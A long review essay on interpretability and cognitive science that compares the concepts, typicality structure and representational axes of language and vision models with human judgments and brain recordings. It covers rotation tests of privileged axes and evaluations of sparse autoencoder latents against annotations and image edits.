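*From Tokens to Thoughts* explains the weak typicality scores by compression. On this account, training pushes models to summarise items as economically as possible, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly. The researchers scored each division *C* of the items *X* with

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β*D*

*I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits needed to specify an item's cluster, which would be log₂ 34, or about 5.1, for 34 categories of equal size. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster. A low *L* means the division is simple and its clusters are tight. With β set to 1, the clusters found by k-means scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters the researchers tried. They concluded that models are more efficient by this measure and that people favour richness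 of meaning.

This result was close to guaranteed, because k-means searches for clusters with a small *D* and the researchers measured *D* in the model's own space. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the seal at 5. K-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, which gives *D* = 0.25 and *L* = 1.25. People pair the two birds and the two mammals, which gives *D* = 4 and *L* = 5. But if the line reflected how people see the animals, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 4 and the seal at 5, *L* would be 1.25 for the human categories and 5 for the model's clusters. Each division looks efficient in the space it came from, so the comparison mainly confirms that the two divisions differ, which the AMI scores had already established.

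The balance between the two terms also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every coordinate quadruples *D* and leaves *I*(*X*; *C*) unchanged, so setting β to 1 balances the terms differently across models unless their embeddings share a scale. A low *L* doesn't seem to make a model more or less capable. Across 13 models, the correlation between *L* and scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, was −0.20 and not statistically significant.

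Other researchers measure the loss of meaning differently and find that people compress very well. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) studied how languages divide up colours. Its objective balances the complexity of a vocabulary against its accuracy, meaning how much a listener can learn from a word about what the speaker had in mind. The study found that the colour vocabularies of different languages are close to the most accurate possible for their complexity. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to names for household containers and animals, which are closer to the items in the typicality datasets.

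Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, applied the same standard to language models. They had models learn artificial colour vocabularies from examples in the prompt, then used each model's answers as examples for the next round. Like people in earlier experiments, the models gradually turned random vocabularies into efficient ones. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of vocabularies found among people, and the other leading models they tested ended up with simpler ones. This gives some support to the idea that many models tend towards coarser categories than people do, but not to the idea that people are inefficient.

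### What an adjective does to a noun's latents

Typicality involves many properties at once, so sets of latents could match it only if they behaved roughly like lists of properties. Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The researchers built 200 sequences, each with a noun and up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition, and compared the latents active on the noun before and after adding the adjectives.

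Typically, between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's latents disappeared. The losses grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. Sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the expected latents on artificial activations made by adding known directions together, so such losses aren't inevitable with SAEs.

The model had probably already used some of the missing latents. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of them had been active earlier in the model's processing. Among the missing latents that had been active earlier, about 80 per cent received an input near zero on the noun, so the model had stopped activating them but wasn't suppressing them. Another possible explanation is absorption, in which a specific latent such as "yellow tool" activates in place of a general one such as "tool", but a similar share of latents was missing in SAEs designed to reduce absorption.

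The results count against treating a set of active latents as a stable list of the properties the model represents an object as having. They are weaker evidence that models differ from people, because adjectives can remove properties from human concepts too. Someone who pictures a spoon as small and metal will drop both properties on hearing "wooden spoon". A fairer comparison would be to ask people which properties remain after each adjective is added, then check whether the latents for those properties also remain active.

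### High agreement with similarity ratings

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, found much closer agreement with people. They studied three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that respond selectively to each concept.

1. For a concept such as "cat", collect 400 sentences about it and 1,000 sentences about other concepts, all written by another language model.
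2. Score how well each neuron's activation ranks the cat sentences above the others. A perfect neuron scores 1 and a random one about 0.29. Those above 0.5 are the concept's "expert neurons".
3. Measure the similarity of two concepts as the number of expert neurons they share, divided by the number that either has.

On 1,000 word pairs from the MEN relatedness dataset, the rank correlations between these similarities and people's ratings were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79, from the smallest model to the largest. Agreement between people was 0.84. Cosines between the models' embeddings of single words never correlated above 0.25 with people's ratings.

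Fedzechkina and colleagues also found signs of a hierarchy. In the largest model, 42 per cent of the expert neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". Across ten such groups, the figure ranged from 32 per cent for occupations to 76 per cent for sports. It stayed below 15 per cent when the researchers shuffled which words were grouped together.

The generated sentences may account for part of these correlations. A sentence about cats may mention dogs, so a neuron that responds to the word "dog" could look like an expert neuron for both concepts. The MEN ratings also tend to be high for things that people mention together. Still, the correlations weren't significant at the first snapshot of training, so the models must have learned something that the sentences alone don't supply. Computing the same similarities from word counts in the sentences would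 be a useful control.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, started from descriptions instead of words. They gave Llama 3 70B a "reverse dictionary" prompt, which lists descriptions paired with the words they describe and ends with a new description. They then took the activation from which the model predicts the missing word. With 24 examples in the prompt, the model named the right object 89 per cent of the time, and the choice of examples mattered little. At 24 examples, the similarities between concepts correlated 0.97 with those obtained from 120 examples, compared with 0.80 when the prompt contained only one.

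Xu and colleagues compared these activations with several kinds of human judgment.

| Human judgment | Llama 3 70B | Word vectors (FastText) |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 similarity ratings, rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| THINGS triplet choices, accuracy | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Categories of THINGS objects, accuracy | 90.6% | 77.9% |

The SimLex result is the more impressive of the two similarity scores, because SimLex gives low ratings to words that are related but not similar. The triplet score is a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.7 per cent. The model did worst where people had relied on the colours and textures in the photographs. The category task was easier than clustering, because the researchers compared each object with prototypes of categories that people had already labelled.

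Llama's activations also predicted how people rank items within a category on a named scale, such as animals by speed or clothing by age. The median rank correlation over 52 combinations of category and scale was 0.82, and the correlation was above 0.5 in 48 of them. It was lowest for clothing by age. These rankings compare items within one category, so the predictions can't come from separating animals from tools. The activations evidently contain a good deal of fine structure, although rankings by speed and size don't measure typicality.

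### Why the results clash

The studies that found high agreement mostly used human data on which a model can score well by capturing only coarse structure. The made-up ratings below, for three birds and three tools, show how much coarse structure can raise agreement.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and crow | 9 | 5 |
| Crow and penguin | 7 | 7 |
| Robin and penguin | 5 | 9 |
| Screwdriver and drill | 9 | 5 |
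| Drill and saw | 7 | 7 |
| Screwdriver and saw | 5 | 9 |
| Each of the nine pairs of a bird and a tool | 1 | 1 |

Within each category, the model's order is exactly backwards. But the rank correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.85, about the same as the agreement between people on MEN, because the model separates birds from tools. Typicality tests compare birds only with other birds, so this separation can't raise the score. Fedzechkina and colleagues suspect that their own task may be too easy, since even the smallest model did well on it. Recomputing the correlation for pairs within a single category would help show whether it is.

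The prompts Xu and colleagues used may explain the rankings by speed and size that they predicted, but coarse human data can't. A description shows whether a bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment, while a sentence such as "This is a bat." doesn't. The dictionary WordNet lists 28 senses for "saw", one of the items in the typicality datasets, but the median item has only two, so ambiguity is unlikely to account for most of the difference. The worked examples also show the model what kind of answer to prepare, and agreement with human similarity judgments rose as Xu and colleagues added more examples.

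The baselines also exaggerate the contrast between methods. Fedzechkina and colleagues report 0.79 for expert neurons and at most 0.25 for embeddings, but they selected the neurons from the whole model using 400 sentences per concept and took the embeddings from single words at the final hidden layer. That layer is a poor choice because, as *From Tokens to Thoughts* found, agreement with human categories usually peaks in the middle to late layers and then declines. Averaging the activations over the same 400 sentences at a better layer would show how much of the gain comes from selecting neurons. Similarly, Xu and colleagues compared Llama with older word vectors, so their results don't show how much the descriptions helped.

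How researchers measure typicality may matter as much as any of this. In prototype theory, an item is typical if it is close to the average of the category's members, but the word "bird" need not be close to that average. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that "motorcycle" shares more expert neurons with "bicycle" than with "vehicle". Measuring each item's cosine similarity to the category's name could therefore miss a typicality order that its distance from the members' average would reveal. Bolik and colleagues compared items with the name. The text of *From Tokens to Thoughts* also describes a comparison with the name, but its table captions describe one with the centre of the cluster, so it is unclear which it used.

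*Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) gives another example of cosine similarity missing a distinction. People think of wings as part of what makes something an airplane, while passengers are merely common on airplanes. In six BERT-type models, "airplane" was closer to "wings" than to "passengers", but such differences largely vanished once the researchers controlled for how common each property is. When they asked GPT-4 to judge statements about such properties, its answers still separated the two kinds. However, GPT-4 is a far stronger model than the BERT-type ones, and GPT-3.5 barely passed the same test, so the better result may be due to the model rather than the method.

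The low typicality scores are therefore good evidence against using the activation for the word "bird" as a direction for how birdlike something is, but weaker evidence that no such direction exists. Researchers could look for one by ranking the birds in Xu and colleagues' description-based activations by their distance from the average bird activation, or by their position along a probe or mean-difference direction.

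### Results on newer models

For newer models, researchers have mostly compared the models' answers, rather than their activations, with people's answers. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) collected ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions from 20 people and five models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but not equally on every dimension. Animacy stood out most from the other dimensions in the models' ratings, while space stood out most in the human ratings.

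Larger models don't always match human similarity patterns better. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 240 sentences for traits such as sarcasm, idiom and slang. The ratings agreed strongly but, as in other cases, a finer measure showed less agreement. The patterns of similarity computed from the ratings differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang, and they changed little from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

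Newer models often give the same example of a category. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports the answers of 105 models asked to name one member of each of 96 categories. The most common reptile made up only 27 per cent of answers, but in 28 categories one answer made up at least 80 per cent, and oak, hammer and carrot each exceeded 90 per cent. These three sound like typical examples, but they don't show whether a model ranks the rest of the category as people do.

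Language models still differ from people in judging what is typical of a situation. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether 28 combinations of model and prompt agree with people about which events are typical in a given context. Agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only GPT-5.4, when prompted to reason step by step, scored above 0.4 on both typical events (0.43) and atypical events (0.51).

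Even if a model's answers matched human typicality perfectly, its activations might not have the same structure. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared each word's nearest neighbours in a model's activations with its nearest neighbours in the same model's behaviour. When the model had to choose related words from a list, the overlap was between 20 and 29 per cent, depending on how many neighbours the researchers counted. When it freely named associated words, the overlap was at most 18 per cent. The overlap with other models' activations was much higher, at 51 to 56 per cent. Good typicality ratings from a closed model therefore give little reason to expect that a "bird" direction inside it would rank birds in the same order.

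## Studies comparing individual axes with human dimensions

A model can place objects at the right distances from each other without having an axis for "made of metal" or "pleasant". To look for such axes, some studies fit a small set of dimensions to a model's similarities, using the method psychologists use on human choices, and compare the two sets one dimension at a time. Others match each human dimension with a single unit of the model, then rotate the model's axes at random and measure how much worse the match gets. Many of the dimensions found in models roughly resemble human ones, but few match in detail. In language models, the native axes match human ratings only slightly better than randomly rotated ones do.

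### Fitting human-style dimensions to an image classifier

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, simulated the triplet task using VGG-16, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, in place of human participants. They represented each photograph by the 4,096 activations in the layer just before the output. For each set of three photographs, they chose the pair whose activations had the largest dot product as the most similar.

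One study simulated 20 million choices by a neural network among 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. VICE, a method that turns triplet choices into sparse, non-negative dimensions, produced 70 dimensions from these choices and 68 from 4.7 million human ones. For each of the network's dimensions, a weighted sum of its units could predict more than 75 per cent of the variation, so each dimension is close to a direction in activation space.

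Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it best. The correlations were about 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually across the rest. One network dimension resembled the human dimension for animals in that photographs of animals scored highly on both, but it also gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Similarly, the network's dimension for string-like things included objects that weren't string-like. Raters judged most human dimensions to be about what an object is, while more of the network's dimensions were about how it looks, or a mixture of the two.

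Before comparing the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues checked the labels of the network's dimensions using three methods common in interpretability research. They mapped which parts of an image drove a dimension, generated images that scored as high as possible on it, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds to see whether scores changed as expected from the labels. The results largely supported the labels. A label can therefore pass the usual checks even when its dimension scores many objects differently from the way people do.

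As with similarity ratings, a model's dimension can correlate highly with a human one even when it orders the objects within a category wrongly. Suppose ten of 100 objects are animals, and the human dimension scores them from 1 to 1.9 in steps of 0.1 and everything else 0. If the model's dimension gives the animals the same ten scores in reverse order and everything else 0, the two dimensions still correlate at 0.92.

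Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people picked the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions, so agreement between their choices is weak evidence that the network's axes match human dimensions.

### Dimensions fitted to language models' answers

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the triplet task. They gave GPT-3.5 a short description of each object and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. Both models are now several generations old. Each model judged about as many triplets as the human participants had, and Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each to match the 66 human ones. They counted a model's dimension as strongly related to a human one if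 their correlation was above 0.4.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that are easy to label | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Dimensions correlating above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Nearly all of GPT-3.5's dimensions had a clear label, but fewer than half matched a human dimension, even though the standard for a match was lenient. Suppose a human dimension is 1 for animals, which make up a tenth of the objects, and 0 for everything else. A model dimension that is 1 only for livestock, a fifth of those animals, would correlate with it at 0.43 and count as a match.

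Neither model had dimensions for specific colours, while people had dimensions for white, red and black. GPT-3.5 had little chance to develop any because its input was general definitions of the objects, but Gemini's input included their colours. The models' dimensions also made some finer distinctions than people's did, such as between vegetables and fruit, or livestock and wild animals. People can tell these apart too, as Du and colleagues note, but they may rely on a broader dimension, such as food, when they compare three unrelated objects.

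All of these dimensions come from the models' answers, not their activations. Du and colleagues compared the two in open models, using 48 objects. The similarities implied by the models' answers correlated with the cosines between their activations at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. Qwen2-VL's answers were also much closer to human similarities than its activations were (0.70 against 0.42), while Llama's answers and activations were about equally close (0.51 and 0.49). We can therefore learn something about how GPT-3.5 compares objects from a "metal" dimension in its answers, but not whether there is a metal direction in its activations.

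### Dimensions that recur across vision models

If many models arrive at the same dimension independently, it is less likely to be an accident of one model's training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for such dimensions in 162 vision models. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of 22,248 THINGS photographs as

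*S*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here *z*ᵢ is the activation for photograph *i*, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then found 50 non-negative dimensions such that the dot product of two photographs' values on them came as close as possible to the photographs' similarity. To score each dimension's universality, they paired the model's dimensions one-to-one with those of each of the other models. They squared the cosine between partners, averaged over the other models and corrected for chance. A score of 0 means the dimension recurs no more than chance would predict, and 1 means every model has it.

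The universality scores, which measure how much a dimension recurs across models, ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The realistic maximum is about 0.84, because even repeated fits to the same model don't agree perfectly. The dimensions that recur across models are mostly the ones people can name. People could find no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent were at least partly about what the objects were.

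Dimensions that recur across models aren't necessarily human dimensions. The study matched dimensions only between models, not with individual human ones, so it doesn't show what share of them people also have. It split each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half and used each half to predict human triplet choices. The more universal half was right 42 per cent of the time, only about a quarter of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling, and the other half was right 37 per cent of the time. The less universal dimensions contributed just as much as the more universal ones to the models' own similarities, so a description of a model that included only its recurring, nameable dimensions would leave out much of how it compares images.

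A further limit of dimension fitting applies to all three studies. Rotating VGG-16's activations doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the fitted dimensions either. The axes come from the method's assumption, for both people and models, that dimensions are sparse and non-negative. If a model's similarities were identical to people's, the method would find essentially the same dimensions in both, regardless of what the model's individual units encoded. Comparing dimensions is a good way to find where two sets of similarities differ, which a single RSA score doesn't show. But a match supports the axis claim only if both people and the model really do represent objects with sparse, non-negative dimensions.

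### Matching single units

Studying native axes requires a score that changes when the axes rotate. The simplest option is to pair each unit in one network with the unit in another that responds most similarly to the same inputs. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) points out that this method makes a network with enough units look similar to almost any other. Suppose network A has a single unit that tracks size, network B has a single unit that tracks tameness, and network C has one of each. If size and tameness are uncorrelated, A and B both match C perfectly despite having nothing in common.

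Their solution gives every unit in a network an equal share of the total weight and requires all of it to be used:

*s* = max Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ ρ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Here ρ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) is the correlation between unit *i* of one network and unit *j* of the other, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight on that pair. The weights for each unit must add up to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of units in its network. A's only unit must now split its weight equally between C's two units, so the score for A and C is 0.5 instead of 1. When two networks have the same number of units, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

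With this measure, Khosla and Williams found that single units in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains resemble each other more than expected by chance. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) then tested whether the axes are privileged in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report that axes are consistent between individuals' brains, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The networks were trained on natural images or sounds, without any specification of which axes to use.

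### Rotating the axes of twelve language models

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, November 2026) tested for privileged axes in the residual streams of 12 language models. The theory that hard tasks force networks to share axes gives no reason to expect privileged axes there. The models had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and included versions of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The test has five steps.

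1. Run a set of words or sentences through the model and record the activation of every unit at a layer.
2. For each target, such as people's ratings of how pleasant a word is, find the unit that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. Measure the correlation between that unit and the target on new items.
4. Rotate the axes at random and repeat steps 2 and 3. Average the results over ten rotations.
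5. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score, and test it on new items too.

Steps 3 and 4 would give the same score if the native axes were arbitrary, and steps 3 and 5 would give the same score if the axes were perfectly suited to the targets.

When the targets were the units of another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with random ones. The native axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. One pair was two copies of a small model, Pythia-160M, trained from different random starting points. This pair had the highest correlation, 0.30, which fell about as much as the other pairs' correlations when de Varda and colleagues rotated the axes.

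This is evidence against a strict version of the view that only relations between points carry meaning. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, defend that view partly by arguing that two training runs on the same data would give "cat" vectors pointing in different directions. The two copies of Pythia suggest that training runs share only slightly more than relations.

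De Varda and colleagues also used five targets based on human judgments or linguistic rules. The sensory ratings measure how strongly people experience what a word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The emotional ratings measure how pleasant and arousing a word is, and how much it makes people feel in control. "Panic", for example, is unpleasant, arousing and low in control. Both sets cover the same 13,372 words. The other three targets are whether a sentence puts something in the right category ("caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "caterpillars, and other gems"), whether an invented word has the right ending, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

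| Target | Gain of native over random axes | Models with a gain | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |

For every target, the native axes scored far below the best rotation in all 12 models. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". The sensory and emotional ratings are the most relevant to the axis claim because they place words on a scale instead of sorting them into right and wrong. The emotion results are the least consistent in the table, with no gain in a quarter of the models.

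### How to read a small but consistent gap

Even random axes can show some correlation with a human rating in this test, because the researcher can pick the best of hundreds. Suppose a model has 768 dimensions, its activations vary equally in all of them, and one direction correlates perfectly with pleasantness. After a random rotation, the best of the 768 axes would still typically correlate with pleasantness at about 0.12. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can push this figure higher. So a neuron's correlation with a human rating is evidence of something special about neurons only if it exceeds what the same search finds on rotated axes.

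The gap is small. Judging roughly by the squared correlations between models, the best native axis accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in a typical unit of another model, and the best random axis for about 6 per cent. The gap's consistency across the 12 models shows that it is real, but this evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds because the models aren't independent. Four are different sizes of GPT-2, and three are different sizes of Mamba, a design that isn't a transformer. All 12 are much smaller than today's leading models.

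De Varda and colleagues let several targets share the same unit, a kind of matching that Khosla and Williams criticised. Their criticism matters less here because a model and its rotated copy have the same number of units and benefit equally from the sharing.

The gap seems to come mostly from training. In Pythia models of five sizes, it averaged 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it treats the native axes differently from rotated ones. If Adam is the cause, native axes could recur across models for reasons that have little to do with concepts. The comparison with human ratings matters because two models could share an axis that no person would recognise.

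A single rotation did almost as well on all five kinds of target as separate rotations fitted to each one. This is less surprising given that the targets total only 23 columns of ratings and labels, while the models have hundreds or thousands of axes to line up with them. But it shows that a model can have separate, nearly compatible directions for pleasantness, taste and grammar even though none of its units tracks them well, which supports looking for directions rather than neurons.

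Given these results, a "fear neuron" in the residual stream is probably a slightly better place to look for fear than a random direction, and almost certainly a much worse one than a direction fitted to people's ratings. Vision may be different, since De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes come much closer to the best rotation in the brain areas and vision networks Khosla and colleagues studied.

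### Brain recordings as a second human reference

De Varda and colleagues also compared model units with brain scans. Nine people had read several hundred sentences in a scanner that measured activity in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue containing many neurons. The researchers matched each voxel in language areas with a single unit of the model. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

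Noise in the scans only partly explains the tiny correlations, because a perfect predictor could still have reached roughly 0.5, given how well the voxels' responses agreed between sessions. When de Varda and colleagues included all the voxels in these areas, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation they could find. That share is larger than the wide gaps for human ratings would suggest, though a few hundred sentences may be too few to find the best rotation.

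If a unit matches a voxel, that suggests brains and models share some structure at the level of single axes. But unlike a match with human ratings, it doesn't help us decide whether to call the unit "fear", because nobody knows which concept, if any, the voxel stands for.

### Why results about neurons don't settle the matter for probes and SAEs

Most concept directions aren't native axes, and we learn nothing about them by rotating the model's activations. Suppose a probe *w* separates birds from other animals. If we rotate every activation *h* to *Qh*, the probe *Qw* gives exactly the same scores, because (*Qw*)·(*Qh*) = *w*·*h*. Retraining the probe on the rotated activations would normally find *Qw*. The difference between the mean activations for birds and for other animals rotates in the same way. So does the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), since rotating its encoder and decoder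 with the activations changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity of the latents. A model's SAE latents could therefore match human dimensions well even if its neurons were completely arbitrary, or the reverse.

De Varda and colleagues trained probes for their human and linguistic targets and examined how the probe weights were spread across individual units. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated on a few axes when the axes were the model's own units than when they were random. So the direction for pleasantness isn't spread evenly over the layer, even if no single unit captures it.

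A rotation test for an SAE would have to keep the activations fixed, rotate only the dictionary, and check whether the rotated latents matched human ratings worse than the original ones. This test would be easier to pass than the one for neurons. A rotated dictionary would point in directions where the activations rarely go, so it could match the ratings worse simply because it fits the model badly. Rotating neurons doesn't cause this problem, because any set of perpendicular axes describes the activations completely. A fairer test would compare the original dictionary with a different one that reconstructs the activations equally well.

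Testing a probe against the same human ratings used to train it would be almost meaningless, because training has already fitted the probe's direction to those ratings. The test would need new ratings. For example, a researcher could train a probe to separate birds from other animals, then check whether its direction ranks birds by typicality better than other directions that make that separation equally well.

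In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) propose a different set of axes, the principal components. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. In an image classifier, the components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one pass through the training images, while those with less variance kept changing. Single neurons showed no such order. Chen and Bonner conclude that components, not neurons, are the natural basis. They may be right about learning, but the components need not match human dimensions. For example, if animals vary equally and independently in size and tameness, any two perpendicular axes in the plane of those two properties are equally good principal components, including axes that mix size and tameness.

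SAEs have also been compared with brain recordings, though without rotations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 sorted the latents into types such as semantic and syntactic, and people checked a sample. The researchers then used the latents to predict the brain activity of eight people listening to stories. The semantic latents alone reached 94 per cent of the peak performance and did much better than random sets of latents with the same total variance.

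Guo and colleagues also used earlier neuroscience to work out which brain regions should respond to which kinds of meaning, such as emotional or spatial content. The pattern they found with the latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the expected one. This suggests that the labels pick out groups of latents that matter for the brain's response to meaning. But each regression prediction combined about 6,700 semantic latents, and this type of regression gives the same predictions if those latents are rotated among themselves. The result therefore supports the labels of whole groups but doesn't show whether any one latent corresponds to a human concept.

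## Matching single latents to human labels and human observers

Guo and colleagues' result supports the labels of large groups of latents, but researchers usually name latents one at a time. They can check a name by comparing the latent with labels people have already given the data, or by asking people to predict where it will respond. Several recent tests use vision models, where a researcher can edit one thing in a photograph or ask someone to point at it.

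### Scoring a latent against existing labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of annotated photographs. CUB contains photographs of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast. COCO contains everyday scenes labeled for the presence of 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained SAEs on activations from two vision models: CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

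They count a latent as on for a photograph if its activation is above zero. Its precision *P* for an attribute is the share of those photographs that have the attribute. Its recall *R* is the share of all photographs with the attribute for which it is on. The two combine into a score that is 1 for a perfect match:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a horse, and a latent is on for 80 photographs, 60 of which show horses. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67.

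The latent may miss the other 40 horses because the SAE has split the concept, perhaps into racehorses and horses in fields. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match attributes with small groups of latents. They pick the best latent, set aside the examples it covers, and look for the latent that best covers the rest. They stop when another latent would not raise F1, or when the group has three members. If a second latent is on for 25 of the missed horses and 5 more photographs without horses, the group's F1 is 0.81.

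A group counts as on when any of its latents is on. This works when each latent covers a different variety of the concept, but not when each covers only one part of it. For example, Klotz and colleagues suggest that an SAE might split "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A group of those two latents would also be on for a bird with striped wings and a plain belly.

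For every type of SAE, groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did. For one type trained on COCO, groups scored 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 latents and 0.40 with 2,048, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same labels, so the activations contain much more information about these attributes than one can read from a few latents.

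Because the score ignores how strongly a latent is active, it bears on the category claim but not on the axis claim.

### Changing one thing in the picture

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the concept. In one SAE, the latent that best matched "sports ball" was most active for four tennis photographs, one of which had no visible ball. To detect such mistakes, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes and 2,534 in which one kind of object disappears from a scene.

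If the editor changes a bird's breast from plain to spotted, the latents for "spotted breast" should switch on and those for "plain breast" should switch off. The score is

*T* = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the latents for the added attribute, counting 1 for a latent that switches on, −1 for one that switches off and 0 for no change. Δ_rem is the same average for the removed attribute. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the editor only removes things.

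The researchers tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents and four types of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each image, and BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of images. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The table gives the results for CLIP.

| SAE type | Match with bird labels | Response to bird edits | Response to scene edits |
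|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in the largest dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match with labels | Falls in the largest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match with labels | Peaks at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

A larger dictionary gives researchers more latents to choose from, so they are more likely to find one that matches a label by coincidence. This may be why the match with labels can improve while the response to edits gets worse. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but the best size probably depends on the model and the data. The response to edits declined less for DINOv2. Two types of SAE also got worse at reconstructing new bird photographs as they grew, which suggests that they had overfitted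 a small training set.

Edits can also change latents that they shouldn't. Latents for unedited attributes switched in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Imperfect edits may account for some of the switches, since the team rejected about 11 per cent of the bird pairs when they rechecked a sample that had passed their automatic filter.

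A latent's correct response to an edit may not justify its whole label. The latents for "orange upperparts" were also strongly active for birds with orange underparts. They would activate as expected if the editor turned a bird's back orange, and only an edit to the belly would show that they don't distinguish upperparts from underparts.

### Asking people where a latent responds

Labels only cover concepts that someone thought to annotate. The alternative is to show people examples of what activates a latent and test what they have learned. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that many everyday categories lack definitions, which leaves human judgment as the standard. It describes an older version of the test, in which people see nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it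 weakly. They then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly.

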